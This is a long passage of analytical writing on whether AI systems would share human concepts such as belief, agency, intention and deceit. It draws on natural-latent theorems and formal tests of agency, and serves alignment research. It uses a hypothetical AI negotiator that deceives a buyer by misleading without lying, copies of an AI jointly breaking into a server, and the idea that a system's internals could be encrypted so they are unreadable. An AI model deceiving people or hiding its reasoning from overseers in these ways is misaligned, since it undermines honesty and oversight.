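Wentworth's favourite evidence is how quickly babies learn words. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he estimates that a learner with no prior idea of what words tend to mean would need about two to the power of a million labelled pictures to learn "apple", while a baby needs one or two. So babies must have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that humans converge on the same concepts, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because a baby's brain is built much like its parents'.

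Human-compatibility is hardest to defend for mental concepts. Even if all capable minds summarised people in similar ways, their summaries might not match the human concepts of belief, desire and deceit. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this by comparing trees with justice. Our concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but our concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents. Another mind might therefore find something close to justice in game theory without finding justice itself.

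Belief seems closer to trees, since people use it mainly to track what someone has heard and will do. Deceit carries blame, and people argue over its boundary when money or reputations are at stake, so it seems closer to justice. Wentworth says in the interview that social pressure turns some words into bad abstractions.

### Two agents and their hidden variables

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover at least two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has latent variables of its own, which we can write as Λ (lambda). The agents agree on the observables, in the sense that they assign the same probability to every combination of values:

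P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model].

Alice's and Bob's latents may be completely different. We want to know when Alice can be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

The answer depends on two properties. A latent has *mediation* if it accounts for everything that connects the observables. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ gives you no further information about X₂:

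P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

A latent has *redundancy* if you can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Measuring any small chunk of the gas that still contains very many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about the motions in a distant chunk, so temperature also mediates.

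Other variables have only one of the properties. A list of every molecule's position and velocity in the first chunk mediates between that chunk and a distant one, but it isn't redundant, because you can't work it out from the distant chunk. Whether the gas is above 20°C is redundant, because you can determine it from any chunk, but it doesn't mediate, because the chunks also share the exact temperature.

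### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so all the information they share goes through Λ. If you can read another variable, Λ′, off X₁ alone or X₂ alone, then they share the information about Λ′, so Λ contains it too. For instance, the exact temperature of a gas determines whether it is above 20°C.

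A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two express the same information in different forms, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do for temperature.

The second theorem applies when Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both their latents mediate. Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

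The "if" half is the same as the first theorem. The "only if" half relies on Bob being free to use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ counts as a mediator because once he knows it, learning X₂ can't tell him anything more about X₁. By the same reasoning, he may use X₂. If Bob's latent has to determine Alice's in both cases, then hers must be redundant, meaning that it can be read from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

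If Bob's latent determines Alice's, his latent as a whole refines hers rather than cutting across it. Each value of his corresponds to exactly one value of hers. He may draw distinctions that she doesn't, but no single value of his latent includes cases that she separates.

#### Approximate translation

Real cases rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in an unseen toss of a fair coin. The error for redundancy is the uncertainty that remains about the latent when you know only one of the observables.

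In one worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, since someone who saw only the second batch could usually guess it.

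The average uncertainty left by such a guess is only 0.058 bits, because only coins within about 0.03 of fair leave any real doubt. These make up about 6 per cent of the possible coins, and each leaves about one bit of uncertainty, for an average of about 0.06. By the first theorem, once someone knows the bias, their remaining uncertainty about the majority is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

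### A broker with one of two goals

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, coins, dice and random processes. The following invented example applies the same arithmetic to a person.

A broker is selling an office building. She wants either the quickest sale or the highest price, and the two are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about her goal. Each day her behaviour points to one goal or the other, and it points to the right one with probability *p*, independently of the other days. Let X₁ be her behaviour on Monday and X₂ her behaviour on Tuesday. Her goal mediates between them, because given the goal the days are independent. The uncertainty left after seeing one day is

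−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.99, this is about 0.08 bits, and her goal is nearly a natural latent. The first theorem then implies that any variable, however alien, that another mind uses to account for the connection between Monday and Tuesday will leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about what she wants.

If *p* is 0.7, a single day leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about her goal. Doubling that gives 1.76 bits, which is more than the one bit we started with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The other mind might use Monday's behaviour as its latent, and then it would know very little about her goal.

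The result changes if we choose different observables. Suppose X₁ is a month of the second broker's behaviour and X₂ is the next month. With *p* at 0.7, thirty days of behaviour leave only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about her goal, less than a single day leaves about the first broker's. Wentworth and Lorell recommend much the same approach for a die. They treat the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables, because treating all thousand rolls as separate observables gives a poor bound. So the second broker's goal can be a natural latent over months but not over days.

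This helps only with goals that last for months. The buyer's belief that the building was sound may have affected just one visible decision, to skip the survey. Many beliefs and intentions are like this, and no way of dividing up a person's behaviour will make them redundant.

The observables could also be internal states. If several regions of a brain or several layers of a neural network each carried the goal, it could be a natural latent over those parts even if it rarely affected behaviour. But people ordinarily see only what others say and do. A machine that could read brains might use categories natural over brain states, and the theorems wouldn't guarantee that these matched the categories people learn from behaviour.

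### A superhuman observer

The theorems require Alice and Bob to share only the observables in question, and Bob may have any number of others. For example, if those observables are the buyer's emails, a system with ten thousand extra sensors meets the requirement as long as it can read the emails.

The agents also need a common way of dividing what they observe. People divide behaviour into chunks, first by person and then by occasion. A system that follows a million conversations might instead group together every use of "as far as I know", whoever said it. The evidence of one broker's goal would then be scattered across many groups, and the goal couldn't be inferred from any one of them. But the theorems require only that one of the system's latents account for whatever two of our chunks have in common, even if the system doesn't think in terms of our division. A system that is good at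 predicting what particular people will do next week presumably has such a latent.

Equal predictions are the hardest requirement to meet, because a superhuman system predicts better than we do by definition. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they still assume that both agents give the same probabilities for the observables. Suppose the broker's behaviour on Tuesday depends partly on how she slept on Sunday and Monday. A person might treat the effects of poor sleep as noise while the machine predicts them, so the two would give different probabilities for what she does on Tuesday.

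However, the first theorem can still apply. Suppose a human concept can be read from each observable and is also redundant under the machine's own probabilities. If the machine's latent mediates, it then determines the human concept, even though the human concept explains much less. In the example of Carol's coin, the majority result leaves out most of what the two batches have in common, but the bias still determines it to within a fraction of a bit. Whatever far richer variable the machine uses could likewise determine the broker's obvious goal.

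Ella's case is different because Jones and Brown disagree about a decision that her ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. A variable that nobody can infer from the observables isn't redundant, so neither theorem applies to it. In general, the guarantee is strongest for the parts of people's minds that constantly show in their behaviour and weakest for those that matter only in unusual situations.

### What the theorems leave open

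A natural latent may not exist. An exact one must be a feature that you can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone, always with the same result, and it must account for everything that connects them. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and that some sets of observables don't have even an approximate natural latent. Nobody has shown that belief or desire meets the conditions for the behaviour of real people. A belief, for instance, rarely accounts for everything that connects two of a person's actions, since habit, mood and the weather connect them as well.

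Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, the translation may be very long. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the example of an encrypted document, which together with its key determines the original text, even though the encrypted pages look like noise. A system could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally, so optimal behaviour doesn't guarantee that its internals are readable. He expects readable structure to come from other pressures in learning, such as the need for strategies that still work when the data change slightly.

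Individual features pose a similar problem. Suppose a machine describes each message by how far it will shift the listener's expectations, how easily she can check it and forty other quantities. Together these might determine whether the message is deceitful, even though no single quantity separates deceitful messages from honest ones. The theorems apply to the complete set, so someone would still have to find the right combination to use the translation.

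The relations between concepts may also fail to carry over. In *The Plan*, his yearly research update, John Wentworth (2025) writes that the theory of natural latents might identify which variables belong in a high-level law but has little to offer about the law itself. Folk psychology has laws too, as Churchland stressed. A machine could have variables equivalent to belief and desire but connect them in ways that no human would recognise.

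Finally, the other mind may never compute the variable. The theorems don't show that belief would be a working concept for it, or even a modelled one. Wentworth and Lorell expect capable systems to use natural latents where they exist. A system with a bottleneck between input and prediction should tend to use the smallest variable that carries what it needs, and a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to use information that is present in all of them. These arguments are plausible and fit the argument from the resources prediction takes, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions and have not proved them.

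### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Critics of the hypothesis say that concepts depend on an observer's goals. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay, illustrates this with a game in which a system moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and flips them. One system earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store a separate instruction for every pixel. If its program has to be short, it will probably learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second system has the same view of the grid and the same limits, but earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. It has no use for halves and will learn "rim" and "middle" instead. The essay concludes that when minds share abstractions, this is almost entirely because the minds are alike.

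Wentworth replied that a failure to converge under different goals would count against his hypothesis, but only if the goals called for general-purpose abilities and the systems had them. Such a system could avoid natural abstractions by calculating everything at the lowest level, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using categories that don't fit the world, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. In his view, reasoning that is both correct and efficient has to use natural abstractions. Differences in sensors also matter less as ability grows, since humans can't see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts for them anyway.

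The reply answers the objection from the pixel game, where each system has one narrow task. But it also weakens the hypothesis, because Wentworth grants that a capable system may ignore many natural abstractions at any given time and learn them only when it needs them. A superhuman negotiator could then be able to learn the concept of deceit but never have a reason to.

People differ in this way even though their brains are very similar. Another commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by imagining a third and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge in case of trouble, although sometimes it doesn't exist. The navigators found Western maps extremely hard to follow. Both groups could get a boat to the right island, but translating between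 their concepts still took a great deal of work.

One response to the pixel game is to put both systems on the same board. Each then has to predict the other, so the first has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". Similarly, as Wentworth accepts, a category that began as an accident of human history can become worth knowing because influential people act on it. Courts cancel contracts over deceit, so a machine that does business with people has to know what courts will call deceit. It therefore has a modelled concept of deceit for as long as courts have power over its plans.

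#### The problem of scale

A further objection comes from physics. Even for a gas, physicists must decide how finely to divide the possible states before they can count them and calculate an entropy, and a different division gives a different entropy. Physics also has no single preferred scale for describing everything. Light behaves as rays at large scales and as waves at small ones, and each description has its own useful categories. Two minds that worked at different scales might therefore share no concepts, even if each had excellent ones.

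Wentworth's account of gases in *The Plan* partly explains when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, though he wrote it for a different purpose. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about a real gas, and it would soon lose all useful information except about quantities that collisions can't change. From then on, only the energy, the number of particles and the volume of the container would help it predict the gas. This is true whatever the observer wants to know and however its mind works.

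But it is true only after that short time. An observer who cared about the next billionth of a second would want other variables. So the physical world seems to determine the best summary for a given scale and period, but not which scale or period to use. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects all capable minds to share one ontology, but less of a problem for translation, since two minds need only one scale in common.

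For mental concepts, the relevant scale is mostly time. Wentworth and Lorell describe random processes in which one part of the state almost certainly stays fixed over some period while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The fixed part is then approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. Over an afternoon, the broker's goal stays the same while her posture and choice of words change constantly. Over twenty years, her goals will change too, and perhaps only her temperament will last. The concepts of belief and desire are useful for predicting people over hours and months, but would be less useful to a system that worked mainly over milliseconds or centuries.

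### Concepts that split and merge

Wentworth and Lorell compare two models that have already settled. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) starts from the observation that human concepts keep changing. Greek astronomers named the morning star and the evening star separately before they realised that both were one object, now called Venus, and Pluto is no longer classified as a planet. Hu argues that a theory of concepts should let them split, merge and shift their boundaries as a learner gains experience.

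In Hu's theory, a concept is a piece of information tied to the rest of the learner's experience by a relation called *determination*. A set of pieces stands in this relation if you can recover any one of them from all the others. For example, any two of a building's price, the deposit and the balance give you the third. Many ways of dividing up experience satisfy this condition, so Hu ranks them by how many more bits it takes to describe the pieces separately than to describe the whole at once. New experience goes to whichever existing concept gives the shortest description. As this process repeats, some concepts grow and others shrink, split or merge.

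Hu also explains how one agent could pass a concept to another using little information. If you tell a friend that avocados are edible, you don't have to list every avocado in the world. A few examples or a short description are enough for her to rebuild the category in her own experience. This works because her experience resembles yours and she has already organised it in a similar way. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes far longer.

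The owner of the office building is in this position when he gives the negotiator a dozen replies marked "deceitful" or "honest". The owner has seen fifty sales negotiations, while the negotiator may have read millions. With that much more experience, the negotiator could form a different category from the same examples, one that agrees with the owner on all twelve but differs in cases he has never considered. The category might change again after the next million negotiations. A natural latent would be more stable, as long as the observables and their probabilities stayed the same.

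Hu's theory is also limited in practice because it measures descriptions by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which no general method can compute. One can show that a set of concepts gives a short description by writing the description down, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. So even if belief and desire gave the shortest description of people that anyone had found, a superhuman system might find a shorter one.

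## Whether agents and intentions form a natural category

An observer who uses beliefs and desires to make predictions has to separate the things that have them, such as buyers, from the things that don't, such as buildings. People call something an *agent* if it acts to bring about outcomes, and they explain many of its actions by its *intentions*. A superhuman system is more likely to keep these two concepts if they are natural, meaning that a wide variety of capable learners would arrive at them.

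Some researchers have written tests for agency that don't mention human beings. If the tests work, a learner with no special interest in human psychology could find the category of agents.

### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs. A *device* explanation of what it sees is a rule that leads directly from the inputs to the next output. An *agent* explanation names a goal and works out what the system would do to reach it. The observer then proceeds as follows:

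1. List the possible device explanations and give each a starting weight. In the most general version, a rule that takes *n* bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter rules count for more.
2. List the possible goals and weight them in the same way. For each goal, calculate the best action in every situation and allow for some mistakes.
3. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each explanation. Let *D* be the weighted average for the devices and *A* the weighted average for the agents.
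4. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule, which gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to their last move and the cell in front of them, while each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 900 to one when it went straight to a balloon. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple rule would probably have missed a balloon that was so hard to reach.

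In another run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. When the agents on the list could never change their goals, a device explained this path far better than an agent did. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, an agent explained it far better. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends on which explanations the observer has thought of.

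A rule and a goal are nearly equally likely explanations of a thermostat's behaviour, because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room close to the setting".

The observer should clearly classify a person as an agent, although Orseau and colleagues don't work through a human case. Suppose the observer follows the buyer through a month of viewings, emails and phone calls. "She wants a sound building at a low price" explains most of what she does, while a device explanation needs a separate rule for each kind of situation. If the best device explanation fitted equally well but took 20 more bits to write down, the odds in favour of an agent would be about a million to one. The agent explanation would have less of an advantage if the observer followed her whole life, because her goals change and conflict, and a full list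 of them would be very long.

The test is weaker when the observer has unlimited computing power, because the observer can then rewrite any agent as a device by writing a program that contains a planner and a goal. This device explanation is longer than the agent explanation only by the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of an agent cannot rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations for the computing time they use. But if this penalty leaves out the agents' planning time, almost everything looks like an agent, so they add a separate penalty for agent explanations. They accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

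This matters less for a superhuman observer than one might expect. If the observer modeled the buyer as a program made of a planner and a goal, it would no longer classify her as an agent, but its model would still include a variable for what she wants.

### Changing the world to see what adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the comparison of explanations looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the comparison may mistake it for an agent. They add that the comparison can't work on a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because its behaviour is already too short to compress.

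The paper "Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if someone widened the pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

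0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten. Once the mouse has learned this from repeated trials, it will go left.

Further changes to the set-up show what the mouse is after:

- The experimenter can disconnect the choice from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does. It then stops adjusting to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been adjusting for the sake of the effects.
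- The experimenter can disconnect the mouse's position from its chance of getting cheese. It then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Cheese was the goal.

A thermostat by itself isn't an agent under this test, because it would still switch on the heater in a cold room even if the heater were changed to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The finished program usually no longer adapts, but training in a different world would have produced different behaviour.

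A person passes the test on her own. If you tell her that the heater now cools the room, she will leave it off on cold days.

Both tests therefore classify people as agents, but they disagree about thermostats. Many useful categories have clear central cases and blurred edges, so this disagreement alone doesn't count against agency as a category. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular. Behaviour becomes the mark of agency, and systems that work quite differently get the same label. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what an agent really is. It is less serious for a predictor, because a single label for everything that will find a way round an obstacle may be useful for prediction, however those things work inside.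 But relying on that label is risky in conditions that nobody has tried.

### What an intention adds to a goal

A system *steers* towards an outcome if it would change its behaviour to keep bringing that outcome about. Intention is narrower. The buyer steers towards a good deal for months, but most of what she does in those months, such as eating lunch, isn't part of any intention to get one.

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. Suppose that on Monday the buyer decides to visit the building on Thursday. She stops weighing up whether to go, looks up the trains and turns down a lunch invitation for that day. A desire to see the building wouldn't have had these effects by itself, since she might want just as much to spend Thursday at home. Her intention settles whether she will go, leads her to work out how, and rules out conflicting plans.

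Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask instead what a particular action is for. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good:

value of the action taken ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth £20,000 to him, the insurance pays £50,000 and he is indifferent to the car. Burning the garage makes him £30,000 better off, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the insurance were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth £50,000, so he would have no reason to light the fire. He therefore intends to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving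 the garage alone would still gain him nothing and he would still light the fire. The loss of the car is therefore a side effect that he foresees but doesn't intend.

The definition needs an adjustment for people who act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good. That set includes all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

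#### Two boundaries for one word

Lawyers would distinguish two kinds of intent in Bob's case. *Direct intent* covers only what he was trying to achieve. *Indirect intent* also covers side effects that he was almost certain to cause, so by this standard he intended to destroy the car. Similarly, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers.

Direct and indirect intent suit different purposes. If Alice moves her car, Bob won't go after it, but if the insurer cancels his policy, he won't start the fire. Predicting what Bob will do requires distinguishing the insurance payment from the damage to the car, but holding him responsible may not. A superhuman system therefore has a reason to use something like direct intent in its own predictions. It might represent indirect intent only as a concept that courts use, to forecast their decisions.

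Intention also depends on belief. Ward and colleagues retell an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. If a machine replaced belief with something else, its version of intention would change too.

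#### Reading intentions off behaviour

Nobody can directly observe what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if, whichever outcome is guaranteed, the system does what is best for its goals and changes its behaviour only when it gains from doing so.

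They apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun. One was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, changed course and so passes the test.

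Language models are harder to judge. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish between these readings, because the added sentence was supposed to change only the outcome and may also have changed what the model believed or wanted.

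#### Steering without commitment

Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers commitment because it applies to an agent's whole *policy*, the rule that fixes what it will do in every situation, including future ones. Bratman means a different kind of commitment. The buyer is committed to her plan for Thursday in his sense because she doesn't keep reconsidering it, even though the plan is incomplete and she could drop it.

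People need such plans partly because they have little time to deliberate and partly because others rely on them to follow through. A system that could recalculate its best action every second would have less need to decide in advance. It could work towards a sale for weeks without committing to a particular way of making it. It would still need commitments when it worked with others, because they couldn't make their own plans without some idea of what it would do.

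Some evaluators already score aspects of intention separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of tests, describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophy. It rates an AI system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. A system could score high on purpose and foresight but low on commitment, and the everyday word "intention" would then only partly fit it.

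### Why many learners might find agents

The strongest reason to expect other minds to have a concept of agency is that the world keeps producing systems that reach the same result by different routes, so a learner will meet many of them. An animal that can move and sense does better if it changes its route when its food moves. Training by reward selects for programs that reach the rewarded outcome from many starting points, and firms will pay for systems that achieve what they ask for.

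A learner that tries to change the world also needs to predict which of its changes will last. Removing a rock that blocks a pipe lets the water flow, but if a plumber put the rock there on purpose, she will replace it, just as Dennett's stockbroker would find another telephone.

Describing a system by its goal can be much shorter than describing its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. They point out that a mechanical description of the network that picks its moves is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict each move exactly, but it is enough to predict who will probably win.

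### Why agency might be several facts under one name

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that being the same person over time consists in other facts, such as links of memory and character between earlier and later stages of a life. These facts nearly always occur together, so people talk as if there were a single further fact about who someone is. Parfit imagined cases in which they do not occur together in the usual way, such as surgeons dividing one person into two, each with her memories and character. We could then know everything about both people and still have no answer to which one is her.

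Sceptics about agency make the same argument about agents. Calling something an agent summarises how it keeps itself separate from its surroundings, represents itself, handles information and pursues goals. These go together in humans, but they don't have to. A route planner works out how to get somewhere but has no preference about whether anyone arrives. A patient in a coma has wishes about her treatment but can't act on them, so her doctor plans and acts for her. The sceptics accept that "agent" is a useful summary for dealing with people, but they expect it to mislead when applied to AI systems, whose designers can separate these capacities or combine them in new ways.

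*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an observer must make some arbitrary choices before calling anything an agent. One is where the system ends and its environment begins, and nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Another is which causes to include in the observer's model, and in some cases a system counts as an agent under one reasonable choice but not under another. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even the pursuit of goals can't be measured objectively, because any measure only shows how well some formal model fits the system.

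One reply is that the sceptics set the standard for a natural category too high. On a view associated with Quine, a category is natural if it is useful to successful science. Agency would then qualify about as well as many biological categories, such as species, which also have unclear boundaries. The sceptics can grant this, since they don't deny that the concept is useful. But it weakens their argument as a prediction about other minds, because a learner may adopt a category just because it is useful.

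Another reply is that the sceptics are attacking a much narrower idea of an agent, as something with one consistent ranking of all possible outcomes. They have a good case against that idea. The usual argument for such a ranking is that anyone without one can be led through a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose a woman would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but has no preference between being a lawyer and being either kind of writer. She might give up good writing for law, and later law for bad writing. But she can avoid this without ranking the two careers, by refusing any trade that isn't a definite improvement. Very capable systems therefore needn't all end up with a single ranking. Those without one would still be agents on Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires only that they adapt.

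The sceptics' strongest point about AI is that the parts of agency can be separated. In a world of people and animals, a learner that sees something pursue a goal can safely guess that it also senses, plans and acts for itself, so the learner can infer a lot from the single label "agent". If many future systems combine a planner from one company, a written goal from another and a thousand programs that carry out the steps, that guess will often be wrong, and a good predictor would track the parts separately. How natural the category is therefore depends partly on the kinds of systems there are to observe, which AI is changing.

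### Copies, merged systems and firms of AIs

Suppose the owner of the office building runs two copies of the negotiator. One handles documents and files the engineer's report on the crack. The other talks to the buyer and never sees the report. If the copies are one agent, that agent knew about the crack and spoke to the buyer, but if they are two, neither agent did both. Nothing about the copies is hidden in this story, yet the facts don't settle whether they are one agent or two.

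Kenton and colleagues' method runs into a similar problem because it groups decisions by the goals they serve. They tried it on a model of a person and a robot that share a goal, though only the person can directly observe her preferences. The method wrongly assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They hope to fix this by accounting for what each party knows. That fix would probably count the two negotiators as separate agents until they shared their files, but it is unclear how many agents it should count after that.

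The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the observer includes. In a common design called actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each will bring. Kenton and colleagues model these as two agents, with the actor aiming to follow the critic's estimates and the critic aiming to make them accurate. A model of the same system with fewer variables has only one agent, which seeks reward. A third model, which looks reasonable, treats only the critic as an agent and leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

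A firm of AIs would have all of these features at once. Human firms already divide the work of an agent, since shareholders supply a goal, a board makes plans and employees carry them out. An ant colony divides it further. Each ant follows simple rules about scent trails, but if someone moves the food, the colony redirects its foragers. A firm made of AI systems could give them new goals with a one-sentence instruction and add or remove copies by the hour, so its membership might change several times during a negotiation.

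Intentions are even harder to count than agents. Suppose a thousand copies attack the same server, and each correctly expects the others to succeed without it. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes will happen whatever it does, so no copy intends the break-in. If we treat the copies as one agent, that agent does intend the break-in, because the outcome depends on what it does. Each copy can intend the break-in if it reasons that the others will choose as it does, because it then believes its choice makes a difference.

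Counting the intentions is no easier if the break-in needs all the copies, so that each copy's choice matters. Depending on where we draw the boundaries, there are a thousand similar intentions, one intention that the copies share, or one that belongs to the group but not to any individual copy.

### Steering is easier to find than agents are to count

In most of these cases, observers who disagree about the number of agents can still agree about what is being steered. The system as a whole changes its behaviour to get more reward, whether we count the actor and the critic as two agents or one. The colony finds the food whether we call it a superorganism or a market. To predict or prevent an outcome, a learner has to know that something is working towards it, but it can often leave the boundaries of that thing vague. Steering towards outcomes therefore looks like the part of the human idea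 of an agent that is most likely to survive in a very different ontology.

What a system appears to be steering towards also depends on the observer's model. Kenton and colleagues show that if a model leaves out a system's real goal, the causes of that goal will look like goals. An observer whose model leaves out the cheese would conclude that the mouse likes the right-hand square for its own sake. Similarly, people might say that the buyer wants the building, while a machine whose model has more variables might say that she wants to impress her brother, and predict that she will lose interest if he moves abroad. The machine would have refined the human description, but both descriptions would still include something she is steering towards.

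The assumption that each action comes from one agent with one intention looks much less stable. It works for people because each person has a single body and a memory that nobody can copy, and can share thoughts only slowly, by talking. A superhuman system that dealt mainly with other AI systems might track which outcomes resist interference, and how strongly, and draw an agent's boundaries differently for each question.

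## What deceit is made of and which parts could change

The buyer's complaint that the negotiator deceived her combines four claims: she had a false belief about the foundations, the negotiator knew the belief was false, it intended her to have that belief, and it chose its answers because of that intention. If any of these claims is false, "deceived" is probably the wrong word.

A compound concept such as deceit carries over to another mind only if all its parts do. Suppose a machine's categories agree with ours about each of the four claims in 95 per cent of cases. If the disagreements are independent, the machine agrees with us about all four in 0.95⁴ of cases, or about 81 per cent. It would still agree about all four in 95 per cent of cases if the disagreements all fell in the same hard cases.

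The parts also have to be connected, because a person deceives only by doing something in order to mislead. Suppose a seller plans to tell a buyer tomorrow that a cracked building is sound, and today he accidentally emails her the surveyor's report on a different building, which convinces her that the cracked one is sound. She has a false belief, he knows it is false and he wanted her to have it. But he hasn't deceived her, because he didn't send the report in order to mislead her.

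### Lying, misleading and withholding

The negotiator said nothing false, so it deceived the buyer without lying to her. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception separately. In his model, the speaker knows the true state of the world, and the accepted meaning of a message is a set of possible states. The message is a lie if that set excludes the true state, true if the set includes it, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. Whether a message is a lie therefore doesn't depend on what the hearer concludes from it.

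Deception does depend on the hearer. Roughly, a message is deceptive if another message that the speaker could have sent would have left the hearer closer to the truth. Write μ(· | m) for the hearer's credences after message m. Then m is deceptive if there is some other message n, which leaves the hearer giving the truth at least some chance, such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of credences that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, m produces a diluted version of the beliefs that n would have produced. When there are only two possible states, this just means that n would have made the hearer more confident of the truth.

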